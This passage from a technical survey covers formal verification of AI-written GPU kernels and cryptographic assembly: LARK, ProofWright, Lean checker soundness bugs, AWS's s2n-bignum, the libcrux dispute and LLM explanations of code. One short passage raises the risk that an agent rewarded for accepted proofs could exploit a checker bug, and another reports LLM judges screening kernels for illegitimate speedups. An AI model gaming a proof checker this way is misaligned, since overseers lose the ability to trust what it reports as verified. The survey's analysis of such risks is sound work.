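Zhang and colleagues first tested LARK on AI-written kernels for twelve single operations, such as softmax and matrix multiplication. Every model had to verify the same kernels. HIP is AMD's counterpart to CUDA. The last column includes the tokens spent on failed attempts.

| Model | Proved in PTX | Proved in CUDA | Proved in HIP | Input tokens per proved kernel, PTX and CUDA |
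|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 466 million |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2,170 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1,617 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3,313 million |

The weakest models proved only simple kernels that process each number separately. Of the five PTX kernels that merge several operations, including FlashAttention, GLM 5.3 proved one and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five, using an average of 107 million input tokens and 1.7 million output tokens. All the failures on PTX and CUDA happened because the agents ran out of attempts or money, or gave up, not because a kernel was faulty.

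GLM 5.3 used 119 million input tokens to prove even a ReLU kernel in PTX. Most of these tokens came from resending the whole conversation at every turn, and cached text is cheap, but each kernel that GLM 5.3 proved still cost about $73. Zhang and colleagues conclude that verification keeps pace with generation. That seems optimistic if a search produces hundreds of candidates that each need a proof, but $73 is a small expense for proving the one kernel that a company runs on thousands of GPUs.

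The proved PTX kernels beat the fastest available vendor library on 11 of the 14 operations that had one, and were on average 1.46 times as fast. However, the tasks are tiny. The matrix multiplication takes under 3 microseconds, so the result is weak evidence of how proved kernels would perform on the large multiplications that dominate a language model's running time.

To look for loopholes, Zhang and colleagues changed one thing in each of several proved kernels, such as a plus sign, an address, a barrier or a loop limit. LARK rejected all 42 altered kernels. Fixed checks stopped 11 of them, a failed race-freedom proof stopped 10, and a mismatch with the standard statement stopped 3. For the other 18, no equivalence proof succeeded, and an agent explained how the kernel differed from the reference. This is good evidence that LARK's statement is not too weak, at least for ReLU, softmax and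 matrix multiplication. A rejected kernel may still be correct, since LARK also failed to prove some correct kernels. The agents that diagnose failures blamed a correct kernel three times, and a second agent overruled them each time.

### PTX was no harder to verify than CUDA

No model's results differed by more than one kernel between PTX, CUDA and HIP. Both GLM models proved the matrix–vector multiplication in PTX but not in CUDA. The PTX proof was shorter because the PTX kernel had one barrier in its main loop, while the CUDA kernel had two. The PTX kernel was also 1.8 times as fast as the CUDA kernel.

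This result removes one possible argument for requiring readable source, that a kernel must be in a higher-level language before anyone can verify it. The result isn't very surprising, because LARK translates CUDA into the same kind of instruction list as PTX before the proof starts. The kernels also differed between languages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the language from that of the program. CUDA isn't much more abstract than PTX, either. A proof about Triton or another tile language might be far shorter, because one operation handles a whole tile, but LARK doesn't cover such languages.

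Simple code structure helps proving agents as well as human readers. Longer compiled programs take more effort to verify. Every model failed to verify a batched matrix multiplication in PTX and CUDA, but it was provable in HIP, where each block ran as a single group of threads instead of four warps. A company could reasonably ask its agents for kernels with fewer barriers and simpler loops, even if nobody will read them.

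### What LARK's users must trust

LARK publishes its assumptions with every proof. The table lists the main ones, along with an important property that the proof leaves open.

| What people must establish | How they can check it |
|---|---|
| The machine model matches the real GPU | Expert review and tests on the hardware |
| The Lean version of the reference matches the PyTorch program | Reading both and comparing their outputs on random inputs |
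| Exact arithmetic is close enough to the GPU's rounding | A numerical test with a tolerance |
| The list of arguments and the launch description match the real call | Reading them in LARK's report |
| The kernel stays inside its buffers | A separate memory checker |
| Lean and LARK's fixed programs work correctly | Code review and independent checkers |

The reference needs the most attention because agents help write its Lean version and no proof covers that step. For that step, LARK relies on differential testing, which has the weaknesses the proof was meant to avoid. But the comparison is between two short definitions rather than between a definition and 300 lines of PTX, and one careful review covers every later kernel for the same task.

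The machine model takes more work. Adding CUDA to a system that already handled PTX took up to 39 person-days. The three languages share almost all of the model's Lean text, so mistakes there could affect every proof. But experts can spend far longer on one model than on each of a thousand kernels.

People also have to check which program a proof is about. Zhang and colleagues used LARK to verify nine of ten kernels from popular libraries. The tenth was the llm.c softmax with the data race. They had to adapt every kernel first. Most changes only rearranged the code, but nine of the ten kernels also had at least one change in what they computed or accepted. So only one of the nine proofs, for a normalization step in SGLang, is about a kernel that behaves just like the published one.

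Some of these changes are harmless in practice, such as treating 64-bit indices as 32-bit ones when the tensors are small. Others matter more. The vLLM kernel `awq_gemm` multiplies by weights stored in 4 bits, but the version that LARK verified takes ordinary 16-bit weights, so the proof leaves out the decoding step that distinguishes this kernel from a regular matrix multiplication. An agent writing a new kernel can follow LARK's rules from the start, so this is mainly a problem for existing code.

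### ProofWright: cheaper proofs with more to read

ProofWright's language model adds annotations to CUDA code that give each thread permission to use certain memory locations, and a verifier called VerCors checks them. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a location and any fraction of that to read it. The permissions for one location may never add up to more than 1, so these rules prevent data races.

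Chatterjee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write kernels for the 100 single operations in KernelBench, and ProofWright proved 74 of them free of data races and illegal memory accesses. The process took about three minutes per kernel. ProofWright verified none without a collection of examples and a guide that the agent built up from earlier successes. In 17 of the 26 failures, the problem was VerCors's constraint solver, which can fail on correct code for trivial reasons. One kernel failed when it added four products per round but passed when it added only two.

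These proofs hold only under the conditions that the agent writes at the top of the kernel, for example that blocks have exactly 256 threads. An agent could make a proof easier by adding conditions that real calls don't satisfy, so people have to read the conditions. Chatterjee and colleagues ask for the weakest conditions possible but can't guarantee them. In their own example, an AI-written sigmoid kernel, whether a race can occur depends on the block size. The first thread of several blocks can write to the same leftover element at the end of a tensor, but only if a block has one or two threads, which hardly anyone would choose.

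ProofWright proved full equivalence with the reference for only 14 kernels, all of which compute each output in a separate thread. It treats numbers as integers or real numbers, and the link between the Rocq proof and the CUDA code is weak. A language model translates the proved formula into a VerCors annotation, and a person checks the translation by hand. The paper's ReLU example shows what can go wrong:

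```
formula proved in Rocq:        (x + |x|) / 2
annotation and kernel printed:  x + |x| / 2
```

Without the parentheses, an input of 2 gives 3 instead of 2. This may be only a slip in preparing the paper. But since the annotation and the kernel contain the same mistake, they match, and the valid Rocq proof is about a different formula. LARK avoids this particular risk by deriving its Lean model from the kernel's text.

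### Proofs about floating-point numbers

LARK and ProofWright rely on tests to check rounding. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, instead prove equivalence for 32-bit floating-point numbers in Lean, and use VerCors to check for races and memory safety. They reported results in October 2026 on 30 KernelBench tasks, with up to five valid attempts at each.

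| Model | Equivalence proved | Safety proved | Both proved for the same kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The last column matters most because the equivalence proof is about a sequential version of the kernel and means little without the safety proof.

The stricter arithmetic revealed differences that don't appear with real numbers. Floating-point formats have both a positive and a negative zero. Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that returned negative zero unchanged, while the reference returned positive zero, so Lean couldn't accept the proof until the agent changed the code. The difference is usually harmless, although dividing by the two zeros gives infinities of opposite sign. GPT-5.6 Terra made a more serious mistake in all five attempts by writing a softmax with a maximum function that ignores NaN. The reference passes NaN on so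 that users can see something has gone wrong.

The floating-point standard doesn't require one exact result for exponentials, so Browne and colleagues represent the exponential as an unknown function f in both the reference and the kernel. Lean can then prove that two copies of 1/(1 + f(−x)) are equal whatever f is. It can't replace this expression with f(x)/(1 + f(x)), which is equal over the real numbers but may round differently. The proof applies to the hardware only if PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential function. People must also trust the program that translates CUDA into Lean and the constraint solver that proves the easier steps.

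Requiring exact floating-point equality severely limits speed. The specification fixes the order of additions, so nearly all fast matrix multiplications would fail it because they regroup their sums. PyTorch's own multiplication probably doesn't follow the specified order either. Floating-point proofs are therefore better suited to activation functions and the handling of special values than to optimized matrix multiplications. Browne and colleagues say they weren't trying to write fast kernels.

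### Bugs in the proof checker

The checker itself can be wrong. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug through which a malicious program running alongside the checker could make it accept any theorem, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. The recommended procedure for checking untrustworthy proofs was not vulnerable.

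Six days later, the developers fixed a bug that could defeat that procedure too, according to Lean (2026). An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and that Lean accepted it. The developers pushed a fix an hour after they received a report with a minimal example.

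An agent is very unlikely to get a wrong proof past Lean's checker by accident. The risk is greater if training rewards an agent for accepted proofs, because exploiting a bug in the checker then earns the same reward as finding a valid proof. LARK exports each proof as a separate Lean project, so users can recheck old proofs after a bug is fixed or try another checker. A faulty kernel still seems more likely to come from a wrong reference or launch description than from a checker bug, and no improvement to Lean would catch those errors.

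### How well models prove facts about assembly

Rao and colleagues took 2,284 theorems from s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of fast assembly routines for cryptography, and removed the human-written proofs. Some theorems are small facts about binary numbers, for example that "p or not q" equals "not (not p and q)" for every bit. Another 859 state that a complete routine for Arm or x86 processors computes the right result. Proving one of these requires tracking the processor's registers and memory through the whole program.

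GPT-5.3-Codex proved 5.3% of the theorems at its higher effort setting, but none of the 859 about complete routines. The test was very hard because the model had one attempt per theorem, saw only the statement and couldn't run HOL Light. Two thirds of its answers weren't valid proof expressions, a problem that error messages could have helped it correct.

The result dates from March 2026 and is a poor guide to current agents. By late October, four models had reached 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified proofs in mathematics. Rao and colleagues warn that skill in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to machine code, and token counts suggest that code is still much harder. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 260,000 tokens per problem on ProofBench, but 107 million input tokens per merged GPU kernel with LARK. The two projects may count repeated text differently,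 but that is unlikely to explain a 400-fold difference.

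## Verified cryptographic code as a precedent

Long before AI systems wrote GPU kernels, cryptographers worked with code that was so heavily optimized it was hard to read, and so important that testing alone was not enough. Every secure connection runs cryptographic code, so programmers write its busiest parts in assembly. In *Adoption of High-Assurance and Highly Performant Cryptographic Algorithms at AWS*, Kostic, Becker and colleagues (2024) report that Amazon Web Services (AWS) handles 50 million requests per second over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. At that rate, customers would notice even a bug in a rarely used path.

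Much of this code does arithmetic on numbers that are too long for one register. The X25519 key-agreement method, for example, multiplies numbers modulo 2^255 − 19, each stored in four 64-bit words. As in addition by hand, the program has to carry from one word to the next. If it adds a carry to the second word but ignores any resulting carry into the third, the result is wrong only when all 64 bits of the second word were 1, which happens about once in 2^64 random inputs. A test that tried a billion inputs per second would take nearly 600 years on average to find the mistake. An attacker who can choose the inputs may find it much sooner, and a wrong result can reveal information about a secret key.

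Arithmetic bugs still occur in optimized code. On 29 November 2026, RustSec, which publishes security advisories for the Rust language, listed one in curve25519-dalek, a library for the elliptic curve Curve25519. The bug was in the library's version for AVX-512, a set of wide vector instructions on x86 processors.

### Correct results and constant time

**Functional correctness** means that the code returns the output that its specification defines, for every allowed input. Cryptographic code also needs **constant-time execution**. The name is slightly misleading, because a longer message may take longer to encrypt. The requirement is that secrets have no effect on which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. If p is the public information, such as the length of the message, and s and t are any two secrets, then

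```
trace(p, s) = trace(p, t)
```

where the trace lists every instruction executed and every address read or written. Without this property, an attacker may be able to work out a secret from running times. Brumley describes an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that recovered a private key from signatures and the timing of messages.

Here are two ways to choose between a and b according to a secret bit:

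```
branching:      if bit == 1:  r = a
                else:         r = b

constant-time:  mask = 0 - bit
                r = (a AND mask) OR (b AND NOT mask)
```

If the bit is 1, the mask is all 1s and the second version returns a. If the bit is 0, the mask is zero and it returns b. The processor executes the same instructions either way. However, a compiler may replace this code with an equivalent branch. Bernstein (2025), in *Fast, constant-time, correct*, reports a growing number of examples where compilers turned similar source code into branches. This is a good reason to write such code in assembly, or at least to check the compiler's output.

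Comparing outputs can't reveal a timing leak, because the leak doesn't change them. Cryspen (2025), a verification company, found a timing flaw called KyberSlash while trying to verify its own code, and the flaw was also in other libraries already in production. Constant-time code also makes test coverage look better than it is. It hardly branches, so tests easily reach every line, but as Amazon Science's *Formally verified AES-XTS* notes, they may not cover every value.

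### Three ways to produce proved code

The first approach is to generate code from sources that people have already verified. Fiat Cryptography starts with a library of general programs for modular arithmetic, which its developers proved correct in the Coq proof assistant (now called Rocq). The user picks a program and a prime number, and the tool specializes the program for that prime and prints it in C or another language. *CryptOpt*, by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, reports that all major web browsers and mobile platforms use Fiat Cryptography's output for small but important parts of TLS.

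HACL* covers complete algorithms. Researchers write them in F*, a language for programs and proofs, and a tool called KaRaMeL translates them into C. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) counts 245,000 lines of F* in the library, and these produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Firefox and Linux use code from HACL*.

Generated C is usually slower than the best assembly, because ordinary compilers are poor at optimizing long stretches of arithmetic without branches. CryptOpt therefore takes Fiat Cryptography's intermediate code and searches for faster assembly. It starts from any correct version, randomly changes an instruction or the order of two operations, times both versions and keeps the faster one. To compute X·(Y + Z) + Z² + Y, for example, it can calculate Z² before or after Y + Z, because neither calculation uses the other's result.

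A checker then runs the assembly on symbols and compares the result with the intermediate code, much as Volta does for GPU kernels. Kuepper and colleagues went further and proved that if the checker reports success, the assembly computes the same function as the original high-level program, so nobody has to trust the search. Across nine primes and eight x86 processors, the code was on average 1.42 times as fast as GCC's output and 1.19 times as fast as Clang's. CryptOpt's code was also 5% faster than the hand-optimized assembly in libsecp256k1, Bitcoin's cryptographic library, but the checker didn't support that code, so CryptOpt's version was not proved correct.

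Amazon's s2n-bignum takes a third approach. Its developers write assembly by hand or let SLOTHY reorder it, then prove in HOL Light that the finished machine code is correct. For multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19 on an Arm processor, the theorem says roughly this:

```
if    the routine's code is in memory and the processor is at its start,
      the output buffer does not overlap the code,
      and x and y point to the numbers m and n,
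then  the processor eventually returns to the caller,
      the output buffer contains (m * n) mod (2^255 - 19),
      and only that buffer and the listed registers and flags may have changed
```

The code takes up 648 bytes, enough for 162 instructions, but a reader needs only the formula to know what it computes. According to the s2n-bignum README, the proof includes the code's exact bytes, which the developers' tools compare with the object file.

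AWS had used Fiat Cryptography for X25519 and Ed25519, a related signature scheme. Kostic and colleagues report that switching to assembly proved correct improved performance on Amazon's Graviton 2 processors by an average of 153%. The gain came from optimizing larger parts of each algorithm and writing separate versions for different chips, rather than from the proof method. Using the Graviton 3 version on a Graviton 2 would have made the code 51% slower.

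The table compares the proofs. All four also depend on a correct specification.

| Project | What the proof is about | What else people must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat Cryptography | Intermediate code | Coq, the program that prints the C, the C compiler |
| HACL* | F* source code | F*, KaRaMeL, the C compiler, some handwritten C |
| CryptOpt | x86 assembly | Coq, the model of x86 instructions, the assembler |
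| s2n-bignum | Arm and x86 machine code | HOL Light, the models of both processors |

The lower rows of the table require trust in fewer translation steps but depend more on a model of the processor. The automatic checks for s2n-bignum test its processor models by running random instructions on both the models and real chips for 30 minutes on eight cores.

### Constant-time proofs and a clearer loop

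The multiplication theorem above doesn't cover timing. It also doesn't rule out reading past the end of an input, because the model treats every address as valid. Since late 2025, s2n-bignum has included separate proofs of constant-time execution and memory safety. The model records an event whenever the code does something that could affect timing, such as accessing memory or dividing, and the constant-time proof shows that these events depend only on public values. Amazon Science reports that, as of October 2025, developers had proved both properties for every s2n-bignum routine identified for use in AWS-LC, Amazon's general cryptographic library.

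These theorems can't guarantee that a real chip takes the same time to run an instruction whatever its inputs. Arm and Intel promise this for listed instructions when certain modes are turned on, but according to the s2n-bignum developers, AMD has no equivalent. The model also leaves out speculative execution, which can leak secrets too because the processor runs instructions before it knows whether they will be needed.

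Proof work sometimes makes code easier to read. AWS's existing assembly for AES-XTS, which encrypts stored data, processed five blocks at a time in a main loop that changed its counter in several places and had three exits. Amazon's engineers gave the loop one exit and a simple counter, partly because SLOTHY couldn't optimize the original. For typical inputs of 512 bytes, the new code was as fast as the old or slightly faster, so making optimized code clearer doesn't always slow it down. The constant-time and memory-safety proofs for AES-XTS were still incomplete when Amazon Science described the work.

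### Post-quantum encryption at Amazon

AWS-LC also includes mlkem-native, an implementation of the ML-KEM encryption scheme with SLOTHY-optimized Arm assembly. Kostic, Becker and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* that it runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as previous implementations on Graviton processors, and 1.5 to 2 times as fast on x86. Outside Amazon, libOQS, an open-source library for post-quantum cryptography, uses it by default, according to Kostic (2026).

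Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, give these proof counts for mlkem-native and its sister project for the ML-DSA signature scheme:

| Proofs as of May 2026 | ML-KEM | ML-DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, in HOL Light | 36 | 27 |
| C code, with the CBMC checker | 191 | 193 |

The two rows measure different things. For ML-KEM, the HOL Light proofs show that the assembly computes the right functions, stays within its memory and, except in routines that handle only public data, runs in constant time. CBMC mainly checks the C code for faults such as overflows and out-of-bounds accesses. The mlkem-native developers state that no proof shows that the C code computes the right answer. There is therefore no theorem that the whole program implements ML-KEM, and the developers rely on tests to check this.

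They also connect the two sets of proofs by hand. The HOL Light theorem for one central routine proves that inputs no larger than 8,191 in absolute value give outputs no larger than 23,594. CBMC uses the limits "below 8,192" and "below 23,595", and people must keep the two descriptions consistent. If someone changed one and forgot the other, both sets of proofs could still pass separately. When a different project assembles the source itself, the program that runs may also differ from the bytes in the proof, because some assemblers swap the operands of an instruction to save space.

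### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen advertised libcrux, its Rust cryptographic library, as formally verified and "free of bugs" (quoted by Bernstein). In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software published vulnerabilities in libcrux and in hpke-rs, a related encryption library. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) now describes thirteen vulnerabilities. Kobeissi calls the libraries CE Labs's because Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a new company of that name in June (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq.

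Nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities were in unverified code. One was a byte-order mismatch between versions for different processors, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in the hpke-rs library, where a 32-bit message counter could silently return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library would then repeat values that encryption must use only once, which lets an attacker forge messages if the library is using a certain widely used cipher.

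The other four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* explains three of them, all in ML-KEM. The simplest concerns a step that expands a compressed number y of d bits, rounding to the nearest integer:

```
standard:                 floor((3329*y + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d)
libcrux's specification:  floor((3329*y + 1664) / 2^d)
```

For d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. For d = 11, the two differ on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, although Symbolic Software says they differ on every input for all the values of d it lists. The specification had been wrong since August 2024, but the Rust program used the correct formula.

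In the second case, the specification for encryption added two polynomials in different representations, like adding miles to kilometres. Again the program was right, because it converted one of them first. The third fault was a lemma, a supporting statement in a proof, that wrongly limited the output of a function for reading 12-bit numbers to 0 or 1. The function can return anything up to 4,095. Someone had apparently copied the lemma for 1-bit numbers and forgotten to change the limit. In Kobeissi's fourth case, from ML-DSA, a wrong specification of multiplication undermined proofs about vector code.

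Bhargavan, who leads Cryspen, had replied to the first batch of findings on 12 February, before Symbolic Software published these three. He argued that verification removes whole classes of bugs from the verified parts and lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. He acknowledged two bugs in unverified code, including one he had introduced in a fallback for a processor-specific instruction. He wrote that no one had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that libcrux was still a pre-release library with some unverified parts. Cryspen was also rewriting its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely. Symbolic Software (2026) had objected that users got corrupted results whichever layer contained the fault.

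Bhargavan's general argument fits the history of HACL*. Besides its generated code, the library has 1,800 lines of handwritten C, little more than 1% of the total. Yet users reported bugs in the handwritten C more often than bugs were found in the specifications, where developers corrected two in nine years. Unverified wrappers therefore deserve much more testing than their size suggests. But saying that the verified code has no bugs is a weak defence if the code counts as verified without a completed proof.

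That seems to be what happened with the three ML-KEM faults. Running the proofs should have exposed them all, since a correct program doesn't match a wrong specification and a sound checker can't prove a false lemma. According to Symbolic Software, libcrux's build was set to accept the relevant proofs without checking them. It found no automatic process that ever turned on checking for the false lemma, although the project's status page listed the module as fully verified. But Bhargavan replied that Cryspen verifies all the code again before merging any change. Symbolic Software is hardly neutral, since it says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, but it cites specific files and lines that anyone can check.

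A proof won't reveal a mistake that appears in both the program and its specification, so specifications need their own tests. A test that expanded zero would have exposed the wrong constant immediately. Amazon's engineers ran their AES-XTS specification on examples before proving anything about the assembly.

Amazon's proofs have gaps too. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in both companies' projects, but the companies differed greatly in how they documented their limits and ran their proofs. AWS disclosed that an elliptic-curve proof uses Fiat Cryptography's definition of the arithmetic, while the actual code comes from s2n-bignum, whose proofs use another definition. Users who know about such a gap can at least test for it.

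### How far the comparison with GPU kernels goes

The biggest technical difference is rounding. Integer arithmetic is exact, so CryptOpt and SLOTHY can rearrange a calculation and the theorem can still state exact equality, which isn't possible in most proofs about fast matrix multiplications. The s2n-bignum model also covers only one thread on one core, so its proofs don't need to cover data races.

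Constant-time cryptographic code can't choose its branches or memory addresses according to secret values, so checkers can run it on symbols instead of actual values, as they do with most dense GPU kernels. Cryptographers accept this restriction for security, while kernel programmers usually meet it without extra effort.

The work required for proofs used to be the strongest objection to the comparison. Kostic and colleagues spent about one person-year on X25519 and Ed25519, including the proofs and the integration into AWS-LC, and considered it worthwhile for code that serves trillions of requests a day. Few GPU kernels would justify that much work, especially if an agent replaces them a month later. However, proofs are starting to take less work. Kostic and Chapman wrote all of ML-KEM's HOL Light proofs by hand, including 2,800 lines for one 150-line routine. For the corresponding ML-DSA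 routine, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the old proof as an example and finished in a week. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes AI agents helping with Lean proofs for the company's own library.

GPU kernels are more numerous, but the total cost may be manageable. At the $73 per kernel that GLM 5.3 needed with LARK, proving one kernel for each of the 7,400 computations behind SOL-ExecBench would cost about $540,000. That estimate is probably too low, since LARK's kernels were tiny and every new chip or number format would add to the total, but a large AI company could afford several times as much. A week of expert help for each kernel, as with ML-DSA, would be far harder to provide, so kernel proofs have to be almost fully automatic. Developers can also save work by proving a clean version correct once and then proving each optimized version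 equivalent to it, as Amazon's researchers have done for some s2n-bignum routines.

Specifications may be harder to get right for kernels than for cryptography. ML-KEM has a public standard, official test examples and many independent implementations, and one careful review of its specification can serve for years. A new attention variant may have only a PyTorch reference that one team wrote last month, and nothing independent to check it against. Kernel references do have the advantage that developers run them all the time, whereas a wrong formula in libcrux's specification survived for about eighteen months.

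A specification is also easier to trust when the operation is small. The s2n-bignum developers trust a formula like `(m * n) mod p` more than their specification of the SHA-3 hash function, which reads like a program and could more easily contain a mistake. A single matrix multiplication can be specified by a similarly short formula, but the specification of a megakernel that merges a whole layer of a model would be closer to the SHA-3 one. The megakernel's unverified wrapper is the code that launches it, including the part that chooses a specialized version for each input shape.

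## Machine-written explanations of optimized code

A proof can establish that a kernel computes the right function, but an engineer who has to repair or adapt the kernel also needs to know how it works. Language models will explain any code on request, so arguably code doesn't have to be readable if a machine can explain it. The strength of that argument depends on the type of explanation and whether anyone can check it.

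| Explanation | Example | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of what the code computes | "This kernel applies softmax to each row" | No direct test | Any mistake |
| Account of why it is fast | "Rows 132 numbers wide avoid bank conflicts on writing" | Remove the padding and profile the kernel again | Effects that another optimization hides |
| Reconstructed source | A readable CUDA version of a PTX kernel | Compile it and compare it with the original | Misleading names and comments |
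| Verdict on whether it is legitimate | "This kernel is wrong for negative inputs" | Run it on such an input | Faults the judge didn't notice |

### Summaries

Researchers have trouble grading summaries because they rarely have a correct one for comparison. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2025) used ChatGPT to write the reference summaries, because human developers had commented only about 14.8% of the functions it examined. A system could score well by repeating ChatGPT's mistakes. *C-ing Clearly* (2025) used GPT-4o to pick the more accurate summary in each pair of summaries of assembly code. This ranks the models, but the better of two summaries can still be wrong.

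An engineer can test a summary by turning it into a program. For example, "applies softmax to each row" can be written as one line of PyTorch, and differential testing can compare that line's output with the kernel's. This has the usual problems of testing against a reference implementation, such as choosing inputs and tolerances. A summary such as "processes the attention scores efficiently" is too vague to test this way.

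Summaries can still help people. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, watched 24 novices and 24 experts work out what two compiled programs did, for 109 hours in total. With a language model's help, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98% and matched the experts'. The novices benefited mainly from summaries of individual functions, while the experts barely improved. Participants used GPT-4o by default, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), and current models may help experts more. The programs were ordinary software, so the study is only weak evidence about GPU kernels. It suggests that explanations do more to help new people follow difficult code than to help the specialists who normally review it.

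### Accounts of why a kernel is fast

*KEET* (Davis, Rydzy and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that explains a CUDA kernel's performance. Its agents read the source and write hypotheses about how the kernel should perform. They then choose measurements from NVIDIA's profiler, and a final agent marks each hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The tool's report cites the profiles it relies on, so a person can look up the numbers.

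One of KEET's reports concerns a 17-line kernel for Gaussian elimination, a method of solving equations. According to the report, the kernel is slow because its threads use only about 8 of every 32 bytes they fetch from memory, and because its blocks have only 16 threads, which fill half a warp. A second model that received this report made the kernel 14.0 times as fast, compared with 12.4 times for the best attempt without KEET.

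Davis and colleagues tested the reports on a model instead of on people. They wrote 20 multiple-choice questions per kernel, and the model answered 82% correctly with KEET's report, a small gain over the 79% it answered correctly with only the code and the raw measurements. The reports also led to the fastest version of eight of the eleven kernels, but a speedup doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because advice to use larger blocks, for example, can work for a different reason from the one in the report.

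Removing the optimization and measuring again, as Trifonov did with tiling, is more informative. The profiler should also show the predicted cause, such as more bank conflicts without the padding. If nothing changes, the explanation may be wrong, or two optimizations may provide the same benefit. For instance, when the cache already catches most repeated reads, removing the shared-memory copy may barely slow the code, although removing both would slow it severely.

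An explanation can also include numbers that a profiler can check. In *Omniwise*, Wang and Awad (2025) trained a small language model to predict a kernel's memory bandwidth, cache hit rates and arithmetic speed from its code alone. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10% of the measured values on two types of AMD GPU. Such numbers aren't explanations, but a wrong explanation is easier to catch if it includes them. KernelBench-Verified's explanation of GPT-5.5's slow matrix multiplication, for example, sounded reasonable but didn't fit the paper's own timings.

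### Reconstructed source

Decompilation is the best-tested form of explanation, because a computer can compile the result and run it. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) compiled 500 C functions for nine kinds of processor at five optimization levels, with and without the original names. They gave the resulting 45,000 samples to eight decompilation methods that use language models. The table shows the three that most often produced working code. Its last column gives their improvement over an ordinary decompiler on an automatic readability index.

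| Method | Passed the function's tests | Compiled to identical machine code | Readability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 58% | 22% | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 35% | 17% | 0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | 33% | 19% | 0.33 |

The most reliable of the three methods, Agent4Decompile, produced the least readable code. It repairs its code after compiler and test errors, which seems to add clutter. In a separate experiment, one round of compiler feedback raised the share of working functions by about a quarter but reduced the readability gain by 18%, because the model added defensive code. No people judged the readability. The methods that accept any language model ran on an open one with 31 billion parameters, so the best current models would probably do better.

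All eight methods did worse on more heavily optimized code, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to decompile fast kernels.

The strongest evidence that reconstructed source code is right is that it compiles to the same machine code as the original, because the two programs must then behave identically. A match is not evidence that the names and comments are accurate, since compilation removes them. For example, a function that computes GELU would match whether it was named `relu` or `gelu`.

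Video game hobbyists have used this test for years. In *matching decompilation*, they write source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original game. The website decomp.dev, started in 2024, showed each project's progress as a bar, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. On 15 October 2026 its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra have made the work trivially easy. In November, *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reported that some decompilation communities had given up.

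Encounter credited AI with writing natural code when people guide and review it, but complained that decompilation had become a "hollow numbers game". Encounter said people were using AI tokens just to raise the percentage on a project's progress bar, and releasing half-finished versions of games that others were still working on. The progress bar measures how much of the code matches, so a confusing reconstruction raises it as much as a clear one.

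GPU kernels are harder to match than games. Hobbyists decompiling a game can aim for source that compiles to identical bytes, because a compiler produced the game from source code. If an agent writes PTX directly, there is no original source, and perhaps no CUDA program compiles to exactly that PTX. An engineer would have to compare how the CUDA and the PTX behave, using tests or an equivalence checker such as Volta.

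*Enhancing LLM to Decompile Optimized PTX to Readable CUDA for Tensor Programs* presents PtxDec, which rewrites the PTX in a more compact form, with its loops rolled up again, before producing CUDA. Its CUDA was functionally correct 2.3 to 3.1 times as often as that of earlier methods. *CuBridge* translates expert attention kernels into an intermediate program that makes the order of operations explicit and hides the details of CUDA. This program can be run, so a mistake in it can show up as a wrong output. It may also be more useful to a reader than reconstructed CUDA, which would still contain all the index calculations.

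### Two judges and 453 kernels

Language models can also judge whether a kernel's speedup is legitimate. In KernelBench-Verified, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch after Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests and a faster baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 separately read each of these kernels alongside its reference, decided whether it was legitimate, and explained why.

| Verdict | Kernels |
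|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

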